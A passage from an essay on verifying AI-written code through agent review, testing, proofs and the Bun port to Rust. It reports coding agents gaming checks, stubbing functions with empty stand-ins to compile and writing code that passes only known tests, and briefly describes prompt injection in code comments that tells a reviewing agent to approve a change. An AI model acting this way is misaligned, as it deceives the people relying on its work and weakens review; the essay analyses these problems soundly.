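Other evidence supports some of these premises. The longer waits that Chen and Stratton found fit the claim about scale, and the participants' failure to catch 61% of silent defects fits the claim about scrutiny. But poor human performance doesn't show that an agent would do better. Monperrus also says that human review stops being an independent check once an agent writes the code. But human review seems more likely to be independent than review by another model, since a person's mistakes probably overlap less with those of the model that wrote the code.

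### How many known faults agents find

CRBugBench, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built partly from human review discussions, measures the recall that Monperrus's argument needs. Its public part has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects. In each task, an agent reviews a real past change that contained a fault people later confirmed. Human reviewers caught 500 of these faults before the team merged the change. The other 500 came to light afterwards, so the researchers had to work out which change had introduced them:

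1. Take a later pull request that repaired the fault, along with the report describing it.
2. List the lines that the repair removed or altered.
3. Look up which earlier change last touched each of those lines.
4. Choose the pull request that accounts for the largest share of them.

This method, known as SZZ, can identify the wrong change as the cause of a fault. Suppose a programmer repairs the shop's download fault by making the orders module accept −1. SZZ then traces the fault to the change that introduced the condition in that module, although the condition was correct until someone changed the stock module. Yang and colleagues used a language model to remove doubtful cases, which reduced the number of pairs of repairs and suspected causes from 1,168 to 689. The remaining pairs are more reliable, but the filtering may also have removed many faults that arise between modules.

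The agents received the whole codebase as it stood at the time and the author's description of the change. The researchers restricted the agents' internet access and did not tell them that the change contained a fault. Each agent ranked its findings by severity, and three language models judged whether any of the top five described the known fault.

| Model behind the agent | Recall for faults caught before merging | Recall for faults found afterwards | Average |
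|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 71.9% in July 2026. The same company's February model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 47.7%. A review by Opus 5 took 9.8 minutes and cost $2.97 on average. That is slower than the "instantaneous" reviews Monperrus describes, but far quicker than waiting a day for a colleague.

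Much of the improvement came from reporting more findings. Opus 5 listed about six per review and Opus 4.6 about two. When only the top finding counted, average recall rose from 36% to 42%. A longer list helps if its findings are true, but these scores don't penalise false alarms.

The benchmark contains only faults that people eventually confirmed, so 71.9% is the share of those faults that the agent found, not of all faults it would find. Nobody knows how many faults in those changes remain undiscovered, and an agent that reports one gets no credit.

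CRBugBench also gives no like-for-like human score. Yang and colleagues write that people alone caught 50% of the faults, but this simply reflects the choice of 500 faults that reviewers caught and 500 that they missed. If the researchers had used 800 and 200, the human score would have been 80%. Their figure for people and the best agent together has the same problem, because it credits people with every fault in one half and adds the agent's recall for the other half:

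(100% + 64.2%) / 2 = 82.1%

### What makes a fault hard for an agent

Yang and colleagues also tested four of the models on 800 tasks from two very large private codebases at one company, where recall fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the faults there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. This difference accounts for about a fifth of the drop. Specialised knowledge that the models lack may explain some of the rest. The models may also have seen some of the public projects' repairs in training, but they could not have seen repairs to the private code.

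Agents have trouble with much the same changes as people. In the public projects, the odds that an agent caught a fault were 2.6 times as high if the fault was visible in the diff. The odds were lower for large changes and for changes that mixed several kinds of file. The size of the codebase made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for the size of the change. This fits the idea that difficulty depends on how much of a program is relevant to a question, rather than on the program's length.

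Agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews and commented on that file in 80.2%, but they identified the fault in only 56.2%. They mostly read and searched, and ran code in about 8% of their steps.

The models also trusted what authors said about their own code. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the author's description both said that it did what the author intended. The comment "no limit on copies" in the shop's stock module could mislead an agent in the same way, since it correctly states what the author meant.

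### Reviewing instructions instead of code

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, found that review agents did far worse on agent instruction files. These files tell coding agents in ordinary language which commands to run, which conventions to follow and which files to leave alone. One careless sentence can change how an agent works across the whole project, but no compiler or test will report the error.

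The researchers collected 1,912 concerns that people had raised about such files in 446 pull requests. They then had three agents review the same changes with access to the full codebase.

| Agent and model | Human concerns that it also raised |
|---|---|
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 1.3% |
| All three together | 6.9% |

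Agents raised none of the 38 concerns about files, commands or practices that had never existed in the project. The largest group was 648 concerns about something missing, and the best agent raised only 27 of them.

GPT-5.5 raised 1.3% of the concerns here but found an average of 55.6% of the faults in CRBugBench, so the choice of model doesn't explain the contrast. The tools also differed, but the tasks differ much more. A fault in code conflicts with what the program should do, and a careful reader can often show the conflict from the code. A concern about an instruction file may be that a rule is unnecessary, too broad or meant for a different reader. To raise such a concern, a reviewer has to know what the project's maintainers want, which may not be written anywhere.

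The scoring was also stricter. The judges accepted a match only if they could quote a passage in which the agent made the same point as the person, and they gave agents no credit for other valid concerns. Two competent people might also raise different concerns about the same file. Without knowing how many of the 1,912 concerns a second person would have raised, we can't treat 3.9% as a measure of the gap between agents and people.

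Still, the missed concerns mattered to authors. Among concerns with a recorded outcome, authors acted on 71% of those that all three agents missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one agent raised. An AI reviewer can therefore have high recall for faults in code but very low recall for objections that depend on a project's aims.

### What a second reviewer adds

A team can use several reviewers in the hope that one will notice what another misses. Suppose two reviewers each find 60% of faults. If they miss faults independently, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so together they find 84%.

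Now suppose that 30% of the faults are invisible to both. To find 60% of all faults, each reviewer must find six out of seven of the visible ones. Both then miss only one visible fault in 49, but their combined recall is

0.7 × (1 − 1/49) ≈ 69%

For n reviewers who each have recall r and share a blind spot that covers a proportion s of the faults, the formula is

combined recall = (1 − s) × (1 − (1 − r / (1 − s))^n)

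| Reviewers | Fully independent | 30% of faults invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 69.8% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 70.0% |

With the shared blind spot, reviewers after the second add almost nothing, although five approvals may look much more reassuring than two.

AI models are likely to share blind spots because developers train them on much of the same text and by similar methods. Monperrus acknowledges that this is a risk when one model family both writes and reviews the code. To reduce missed faults, he suggests having several independent agents, possibly using different models, review each change and approving it only if they all agree.

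The evidence so far for using several AI reviews is discouraging. In CRBugBench, merging three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised average recall, the share of bugs found, from 57.3% to 60.8%, at about three and a half times the cost. Merging reviews from three different models gave 59.8%, whereas recall would have been about 92% if the models' errors had been independent. Shared blind spots may not explain the whole gap, because only the top five findings counted and the agent that merged the reviews may have discarded some correct ones. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive review raised its recall by 5.3 points at a similar cost.

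People and agents also seem to miss some of the same faults. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the faults that human reviewers had caught but only 64.2% of those they had missed. The two figures should be about equal if the agent's misses were unrelated to people's. However, the researchers collected the two groups of faults in different ways, which could also explain some of the gap.

Reviewers that find different problems can still miss most of them if each finds very little. The three agents that reviewed instruction files mostly raised different concerns, with only three in common, but together they still missed 93%.

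*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) gives examples of blind spots that AI reviewers share. In one small experiment, four AI tools reviewed five short functions, five times each. Each function broke a professional rule that a reader couldn't work out from the code. One allowed a code for the external cause of an injury to be a patient's main diagnosis, which medical coding rules forbid. All 20 reviews missed this error. Another function swapped the reserve fuel times for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini flagged the swap every time, but the other three tools never did, and Claude's output asserted that the swapped values were the official rule.

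Adding different models therefore helps only if at least one of them knows the rule. Zietsman worked alone and chose the faults to test this idea, so the experiment shows that shared blind spots exist but not how common they are. In an earlier version of the test, the functions' descriptions stated the rules, so the reviewer could check the code against them. Writing such rules down for the agent may be more useful than adding another agent.

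Agreement between models is weak confirmation because they can make the same mistake. Yang, He and Zhou examined one instruction file on which Claude and Codex both told the author that Java 25 was the latest version with long-term support, although a person had confirmed that it was Java 21. The researchers call this a fabrication, but Java 25 did become a long-term release in September 2025, so both models may have erred by applying later knowledge to an older change.

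### When people start from an AI review

A person and an agent can also review a change together. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle faults into ChatGPT's answers and rated critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained the model to be more likely to produce highly rated critiques. CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted faults than contractors who typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer and could run the code.

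In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary faults than the model alone. Contractors with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The contractors were sometimes unfamiliar with the libraries in the code, and most of the faults used to train CriticGPT came from the same process as the faults inserted for the test. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about experienced reviewers working on their own systems.

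In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested 29 people with industry experience, all but one of them working developers. They planted 48 issues in 12 small programs, including faults, duplicated code and misleading documentation. Participants reviewed some programs alone, some with a review by GPT-4, and some with a review that listed every planted issue and that the researchers presented as an AI's work.

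| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of issues reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Median share of planted issues found | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |

With GPT-4's review, participants reported more minor issues but no more of the serious ones. GPT-4 had overlooked some important faults, such as a conversion to hexadecimal (base 16) that used base 8. The differences in time were not statistically significant, but even a complete review showed no sign of saving time, because participants still had to check each comment against the code.

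GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If participants had searched as well as they did alone, and had missed issues independently of the model, they would have found roughly

1 − (1 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.42) = 71%

Reviewers who saw the AI's review found 50% of the problems in the code, so it seems to have replaced part of their own search. They kept an average of 89% of the AI's findings and mostly stayed near the lines it mentioned. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the AI's review only after they have finished their own. That won't save time, but it keeps their search independent of the AI's.

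GPT-4 is far behind current models, and a better agent would list more of the right issues. But the effect on people's attention could remain, and it would matter most for the faults the agent still misses.

Reports from companies are mixed and also concern older systems. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), four of nine developers said an AI reviewer had saved them time over 15 days. Describing its failures, four said it sometimes only explained the code, three said it focused on irrelevant areas, and two said it was wrong. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred to start from an AI's review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted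 on many automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close. None of these results shows whether fewer serious faults reached users.

### Who checks the reviewing agent

When an agent approves a change without comment, the team can't tell whether the change is sound or the agent missed a fault. Monperrus wants agents to report how confident they are and to abstain when they don't know. He concedes that a model may silently approve a change where a person would express doubt. A stated confidence level would not have helped with the reserve fuel times, because Claude was sure of the wrong rule.

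To measure an agent's recall, Yang and colleagues recommend building a test from faults in the team's own history and repeating it when the model changes, because a better model can still miss faults that its predecessor caught. In some comparisons this happened in up to 8.9% of tasks. If an agent finds 72 of 100 past faults, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so the test is precise enough to detect a serious decline but not a small one.

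Such a test has the same gap as CRBugBench, because it omits faults that people and agents have both overlooked. To look for those faults, the team needs people to examine a sample of approved changes closely without first seeing the agent's review, or needs checks that don't depend on reading the code.

False alarms also need checking. Yang, He and Zhou cite one benchmark in which only about 5% of agents' comments were correct when recall was high, and an industrial tool whose comments were correct about 75% of the time. At 5%, someone has to check about 20 comments to find one that is correct. A coding agent that acts on the comments automatically may change correct code.

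The code under review can also influence the reviewer. Monperrus warns that an attacker could hide instructions in a comment or a name that tell the agent to approve the change, and says nobody has fully solved this problem. Code can also influence the reviewer without an attacker. Yang, He and Zhou found cases in which an agent loaded the instruction file under review as its own instructions and obeyed the rules it was supposed to assess. A team could reduce this risk by giving the reviewing agent the version of the file from before the change.

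Agarwal and colleagues found that practitioners disagree about how much of this work people can hand over. Yang and colleagues would let agents write and review changes without supervision only if the changes are narrow and a mistake would do little harm. Monperrus would allow it for most changes. Under either rule, someone has to decide which changes are safe to leave to agents, and the diff may be a poor guide. The shop's change to its stock module is two lines long and looks routine, but it would stop the shop from selling any downloads.

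## Checking behaviour without reading all the code

One test order for a download would have exposed the fault in the shop's stock module, even if nobody had read the code. Checks like this look at what a program does, so they don't become harder just because the code is long. But they still require some understanding from the people who rely on them. A tester needs to know which inputs matter and what the right answers are. Someone who compares a new program with an old one needs to know how far to trust the old one. A mathematical proof helps only someone who understands the statement it proves.

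### How much a passed test tells you

Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that tests are very effective at revealing faults but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". This is because any practical set of tests tries only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

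Tests can still support a weaker claim. Suppose a program fails on a share p of the inputs it meets in everyday use, and a tester picks n of those inputs at random. The chance that all n tests pass is

(1 − p)^n

If a program fails on 1% of inputs, the chance that it passes 300 random tests is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So when all 300 tests pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If n tests all pass and n is large, the limit at the same confidence is roughly 3 / n.

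| Random tests, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

A 1% limit on the error rate is not very reassuring. A shop's software could pass 300 tests and still get 100 of its 10,000 daily orders wrong.

The calculation also holds only for inputs like those tested. If one order in 500 comes to exactly 50 euros, 300 random orders have a 55% chance of including none, in which case the tests miss the "more than 50" fault. Someone who knows the shipping rule can find it with a single test at exactly 50 euros. Attackers are a worse problem because they search for inputs that make a program fail, so a low failure rate among ordinary customers is weak evidence of how the program would hold up against them.

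The tests must also be new to whoever wrote the code. If a coding agent revises its program until 300 tests pass, passing them is weak evidence that the program will work on other inputs, because it may handle only those 300 cases. The model that Wen and colleagues trained to pass two easy tests produced code of this kind. A team can keep some tests hidden from the agent, but once the agent has seen why a hidden test failed, that test no longer counts as new.

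### Passing tests and still not good enough to merge

Tests also leave out much of what a team wants from a change. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with maintainers' judgements in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and tests decide whether an agent has solved each one. METR asked four maintainers from three of those projects to judge 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests, as they would judge ordinary pull requests. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI system had written each change.

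The maintainers also judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for inconsistency between reviewers, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a rate of 34% would become a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

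Some rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, which the tests missed. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The gap therefore reflects both faulty behaviour and reviewers' concerns about maintaining the code, and a team that never intends to read its code may not share those concerns.

METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what AI can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a person would usually revise the change after a first review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

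Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that programmers often write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject other correct solutions. To check for this, METR had maintainers review changes that had failed the tests, and found overly strict tests in only one of 27 problems.

### The port of Bun

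An existing program can supply far more correct answers to check new code against than people could write by hand. A recent example is Bun, a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs. Its founder, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and mistakes in managing memory caused many of Bun's crashes. In May 2026 he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes.

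Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original code had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and that the translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he had an interest in the model's success.

The translation added 1,009,272 lines in a single pull request. At 1,600 lines a day, reading it all would take about 631 working days, or two and a half years. Sumner read much of the new code next to the old and relied on other checks for the rest.

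| Check | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Trial run | Agents translated three files before they started on all 1,448 |
| Compiler | It reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through |
| Review agents | At least two examined each change and looked for reasons why it was wrong |
| Test suite | More than a million comparisons with expected results on each of the three platforms for which he gives figures |
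| Fuzzing, after the merge | A tool ran Bun's parsers, which read code and data files, 100 billion times on generated input, which led to about 15 repairs |

The test suite mattered most. It was in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked on the Zig and Rust versions.

Sumner also had to understand how the agents were working. When he told them to get the code to compile, they replaced some troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the review agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, rather than repairing these cases by hand. Within a few hours the agents had stopped doing both.

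### Faults that a million comparisons missed

The finished translation passed every test on six platforms. By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions that the tests had missed, things that had worked in the old version and failed in the new one. The team had fixed them all by then.

Most of the bugs came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line ran an operation that added a file to a list, and checked that it gave the expected result. Zig always runs the operation. The Rust version used a kind of check that the compiler removes from released programs, along with everything inside it, so those programs never added the file. The development version kept the check, so programmers who ran it saw nothing wrong.

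In another case, an agent left 64 as a temporary value and marked it as temporary in a comment. This lowered the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. An ordinary test would be unlikely to use 270,000 file names, but a person who read the comment could have seen at once that the value needed attention.

The lower limit also exposed an off-by-one error in the original Zig code. The agents had copied the error, and comparing a new program with an old one can't reveal a fault that both share.

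Outside reports are mixed. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* relays critics' complaint that the team adapted some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted a test, but that doesn't rule out changes to the tests. Some changes may have been reasonable. For example, one test required an error when Bun read data nested 25,000 levels deep, but the Rust version used less memory for such data and read it successfully.

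Prisma, which runs a hosting service on Bun, tested the new version for the memory leaks and connection failures it had seen in the old one, and found that the new version behaved better. In July the blogger Simon Willison (2026) searched his copy of Claude Code for the names of the translated files and found 563 of them, which confirmed that the Rust version was already in wide use.

The 11 days cover only the work up to the merge. The first stable release, described by Bun (2026), came 14 weeks later, on 20 August, though it also contained many new features. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, complains of repeatedly broken promises about the release date. He counted 15,800 commits by one bot in a month, against 790 by Sumner, and more than 5,000 pull requests awaiting a decision. A project can translate its old code quickly and still struggle to decide which new changes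 to accept.

### When there is no older program

An oracle is anything used to decide whether a program's output is correct. Bun's port had an unusually good one, because the old version showed what the new one should do in almost every case. *Bun's Migration from Zig to Rust as a Potential Case Study* therefore treats a successful port as a narrower achievement than building a large new system.

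Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, thinks this objection underrates the port. In his view, AI can produce highly complex software and refine it until it works "if you can build a verification system" and give proper direction. For new software, building that verification system is the hard part. Suppose the online shop wants to introduce loyalty points. Someone has to decide whether customers earn points on shipping and whether they lose them when they return an item, because no older program contains the answers. If a coding agent guesses and then writes tests based on its guess, the code will pass the tests even if the shop wanted something else.

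Some new software has a partial oracle. Bun is meant to replace Node.js, an established program for running JavaScript, so its developers can use Node.js's own tests. They added 1,517 of these in the August release. In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced another port, this time of a tool that checks TypeScript code for errors. The port passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests, which define how such a tool should behave.

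A team can also test for properties that every correct answer must have. A charge and an equal refund should add up to zero, the number of copies in stock should never be negative, and a file should be the same after the program saves and reloads it. A machine can check rules like these on millions of inputs without being given the correct answer for any of them. But a wrong answer can also satisfy a rule. For example, a billing program that ignored every transaction would pass the refund test, because its total would be zero.

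### What a proof leaves people to trust

Formal verification replaces a sample of inputs with a proof that covers all of them. It involves four things:

| Part | What it is | Does someone have to understand it? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A precise statement of what the program must do | Yes |
| Program | The code itself | No |
| Proof | A chain of steps showing that the program meets the specification | No |
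| Proof checker | A program that confirms that every step is valid | Its developers do, and everyone else has to trust it |

Dijkstra's plan to develop a program and its proof together would have required programmers to understand both. With a proof checker, other people do not have to understand both, because the checker rejects a wrong proof no matter who wrote it. The checker can be much smaller than the programs it helps verify, so experts can examine it closely once and use it many times.

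A proof checker can work despite Rice's theorem because it only has to check the proof it is given. If nobody can find a proof, the program remains unverified, even though it may be correct.

A proof about the shop's code could cover cases that people and tests tend to miss. When two customers order the last copy at the same time, their checks and subtractions can happen in six sequences, and four of these oversell. A test rarely produces one of the four. A proof that the shop never sells a copy it doesn't have must cover all six sequences, so it would fail until a programmer combined the check and the subtraction into one step.

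A proof would also catch the −1 for downloads if the specification required the shop to accept any order for an item it can supply. The proof for the orders module would fail after the change to the stock module, even if nobody had suspected that the two modules affected each other.

But people still depend on assumptions that the proof doesn't establish. The compiler has to translate the program correctly, the machine has to run it correctly, and other software has to behave as the proof assumes. Above all, the specification has to state what people want. If the shop's specification made shipping free for orders of "more than 50 euros", a program with that fault could be proved correct.

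### A sorting program that returns nothing

An incomplete specification can approve a program that is obviously useless. Suppose a team wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies that the output must be in ascending order. An agent could submit this:

```
def sort(numbers):
    return []
```

The function always returns an empty list. An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the function meets the specification, and the proof takes one line. The team can rule this function out by adding conditions to the specification, but they can easily stop before adding enough. The table shows what could happen with the input 3, 1, 2.

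| Specification | Wrong output that it allows |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | The empty list |
| It also has as many numbers as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| In addition, every number in it occurs in the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| The output is in ascending order, and every number occurs exactly as often as in the input | None |

The last specification fully determines the result, since only 1, 2, 3 satisfies it, but it doesn't limit how long the program takes. A program could try every arrangement of the list until it found the right one, which could take more than two quintillion attempts for 20 different numbers. If the team later sorts orders by price, the specification also doesn't determine which of two equally expensive orders comes first.

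A person can check this specification much more easily than a fast sorting program, which may be hundreds of lines long. Specifications save the most effort for tasks like sorting, where the result is easy to describe but hard to compute efficiently. They save less for much business software. The shop's shipping rule takes about one line to state and one line to program, so a specification of all such rules might be nearly as long as the code and as easy to get wrong.

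The team can also test the specification itself, by checking that it rejects clearly wrong outputs or by asking an agent to find an obviously wrong program that still meets it. This safeguard is especially important when an AI system writes both the specification and the code, because a weak specification is easier for its code to satisfy.

### From seL4 to proofs written by AI

For decades, verification was too expensive for most software. The best-known success is seL4, the core of an operating system. When its developers announced their proof in 2009, the program had roughly 8,700 lines of C code and the proof had about 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of code. The proof also depended on the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of low-level code being correct.

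Language models could reduce this effort considerably, since nobody has to read or trust the proofs they write. By 2025 they could write short programs with valid proofs for many exercises, especially in languages where an automatic solver fills in most of the steps. But exercises usually come with a specification, which a working team has to write itself.

A proof tool also doesn't guarantee that people and AI work well together. In the 2025 experiment on verified bug fixes, the programmers who did worse with a language model had such a tool to check their repairs. The tool could reject wrong repairs, but somebody still had to find the right ones.

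A modest form of proof is already in everyday use. Rust's compiler guarantees that ordinary Rust code never uses a piece of memory after the program has given it up. Programmers don't have to write a specification for this, because the rule is the same for every program. They can switch off some of the compiler's checks in sections marked "unsafe". In July these made up about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines, so someone worried about memory errors could concentrate on less than 4% of the code. The compiler doesn't check whether the rest does what its users want.

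### Whether code has to stay readable

If people can judge programs by these methods, they may have less need to be able to read the code, and some computer scientists would let it become opaque. Descriptive names and short functions exist for human readers, and a model that didn't have to provide them might find better solutions. Chess and Go programs first imitated people, then learned by playing against themselves, and now make strong moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. On this view, people would study a program's behaviour by experiment, as physicists study nature, and have an AI system make any repairs.

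The best evidence for this position is that people already depend on code they never read. Few programmers look at the machine instructions that a compiler produces. But compilers work from a definition of the programming language, and their many users soon notice common faults. Chess programs are even easier to check, because the rules determine who has won. Both examples support relying on unread code where it is easy to tell right behaviour from wrong, which it often isn't for a new program.

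The Bun port is weaker support for this approach than it may seem, because people could still read the code whenever they needed to. Sumner had the agents follow the structure of the Zig code closely so that his team could maintain the result, and he expects anyone who understood the old code to understand the new. Prisma is satisfied with the new version but wants people to review the translated code and rework parts of it in pieces small enough to reason about. The port does show that a large body of code can go into use before anyone has read all of it.

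Osmani (2026) is among those who want code to stay readable. In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, he advises programmers never to commit code they can't explain and recommends breaking agents' work into small changes. He asks how an engineer can fix a failure at two in the morning if even the author can't say why the code works. He also cites the maintainers of the programming language OCaml, who rejected an AI-written change of 13,000 lines because nobody had time to review it, though the code wasn't necessarily bad.

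The strongest reason for readable code is that tests and specifications cover only what someone has thought of. Someone reading Bun's code could easily see the temporary value, but it was almost impossible to detect from the program's behaviour. Someone could also deliberately hide a fault, such as making a login page admit anyone who types a certain 20-character password. Random tests would practically never find it, but a reader might notice the password in the code.

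People may not understand code even when it is readable. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues could read all of the agent's short programs and still missed most of the silent defects. Badly organised code may also be harder for AI systems to change, but the habits that help people may not help a model. For example, people avoid repeating code because they overlook some copies when they make a change. An agent that reliably found every copy would have less reason to avoid repetition.

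### Where to spend the reading time

Even people who want all code to be readable don't expect anyone to read all of it with equal care. Osmani wants each change's author to state its purpose and level of risk, show evidence that it works, and name one or two places that need a person's judgment. If the change affects logins, payments, secrets such as passwords, or input from untrusted sources, he also wants a security tool to check it and a person to work out how an attacker could abuse it.

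Suppose agents submit 100 changes a week, each with a 5% chance of a fault. Reviewers have time to examine ten carefully, and they find 60% of the faults in those ten.

| Type of change | Number | Loss from a fault | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly risky | 10 | €100,000 | €50,000 |
| Risky, but looks routine | 2 | €100,000 | €10,000 |
| Routine | 88 | €1,000 | €4,400 |

The total expected loss is €64,400. Reviewing ten changes chosen at random would reduce it by an average of 6%, or about €3,900. Reviewing the ten clearly risky changes would reduce it by €30,000, with the same amount of work.

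Of the €34,400 that remains, €10,000 comes from the two changes that only look routine. The shop's change to its stock module is of this kind, because it looks routine only in that it doesn't involve logins, payments or secrets. A team can look for such changes by examining a few supposedly routine ones at random each week. It can also rate a change's risk by how many other parts of the program use the changed code, which a tool can count, rather than by how the change looks.

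A team can also limit the damage from faults it hasn't found yet. If the shop gives a new version to 1% of its customers first, a serious fault affects far fewer orders, and the team can quickly return to the old version. Those customers also supply the realistic input that the 3 / n rule requires. Bun's developers did something similar by offering a preview version before the stable release, and Claude Code had been running on the Rust version for two months by then.

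However, the rule counts only failures that somebody notices. A crash leaves a record, but a customer who can't buy a download may go to another shop without reporting the problem.
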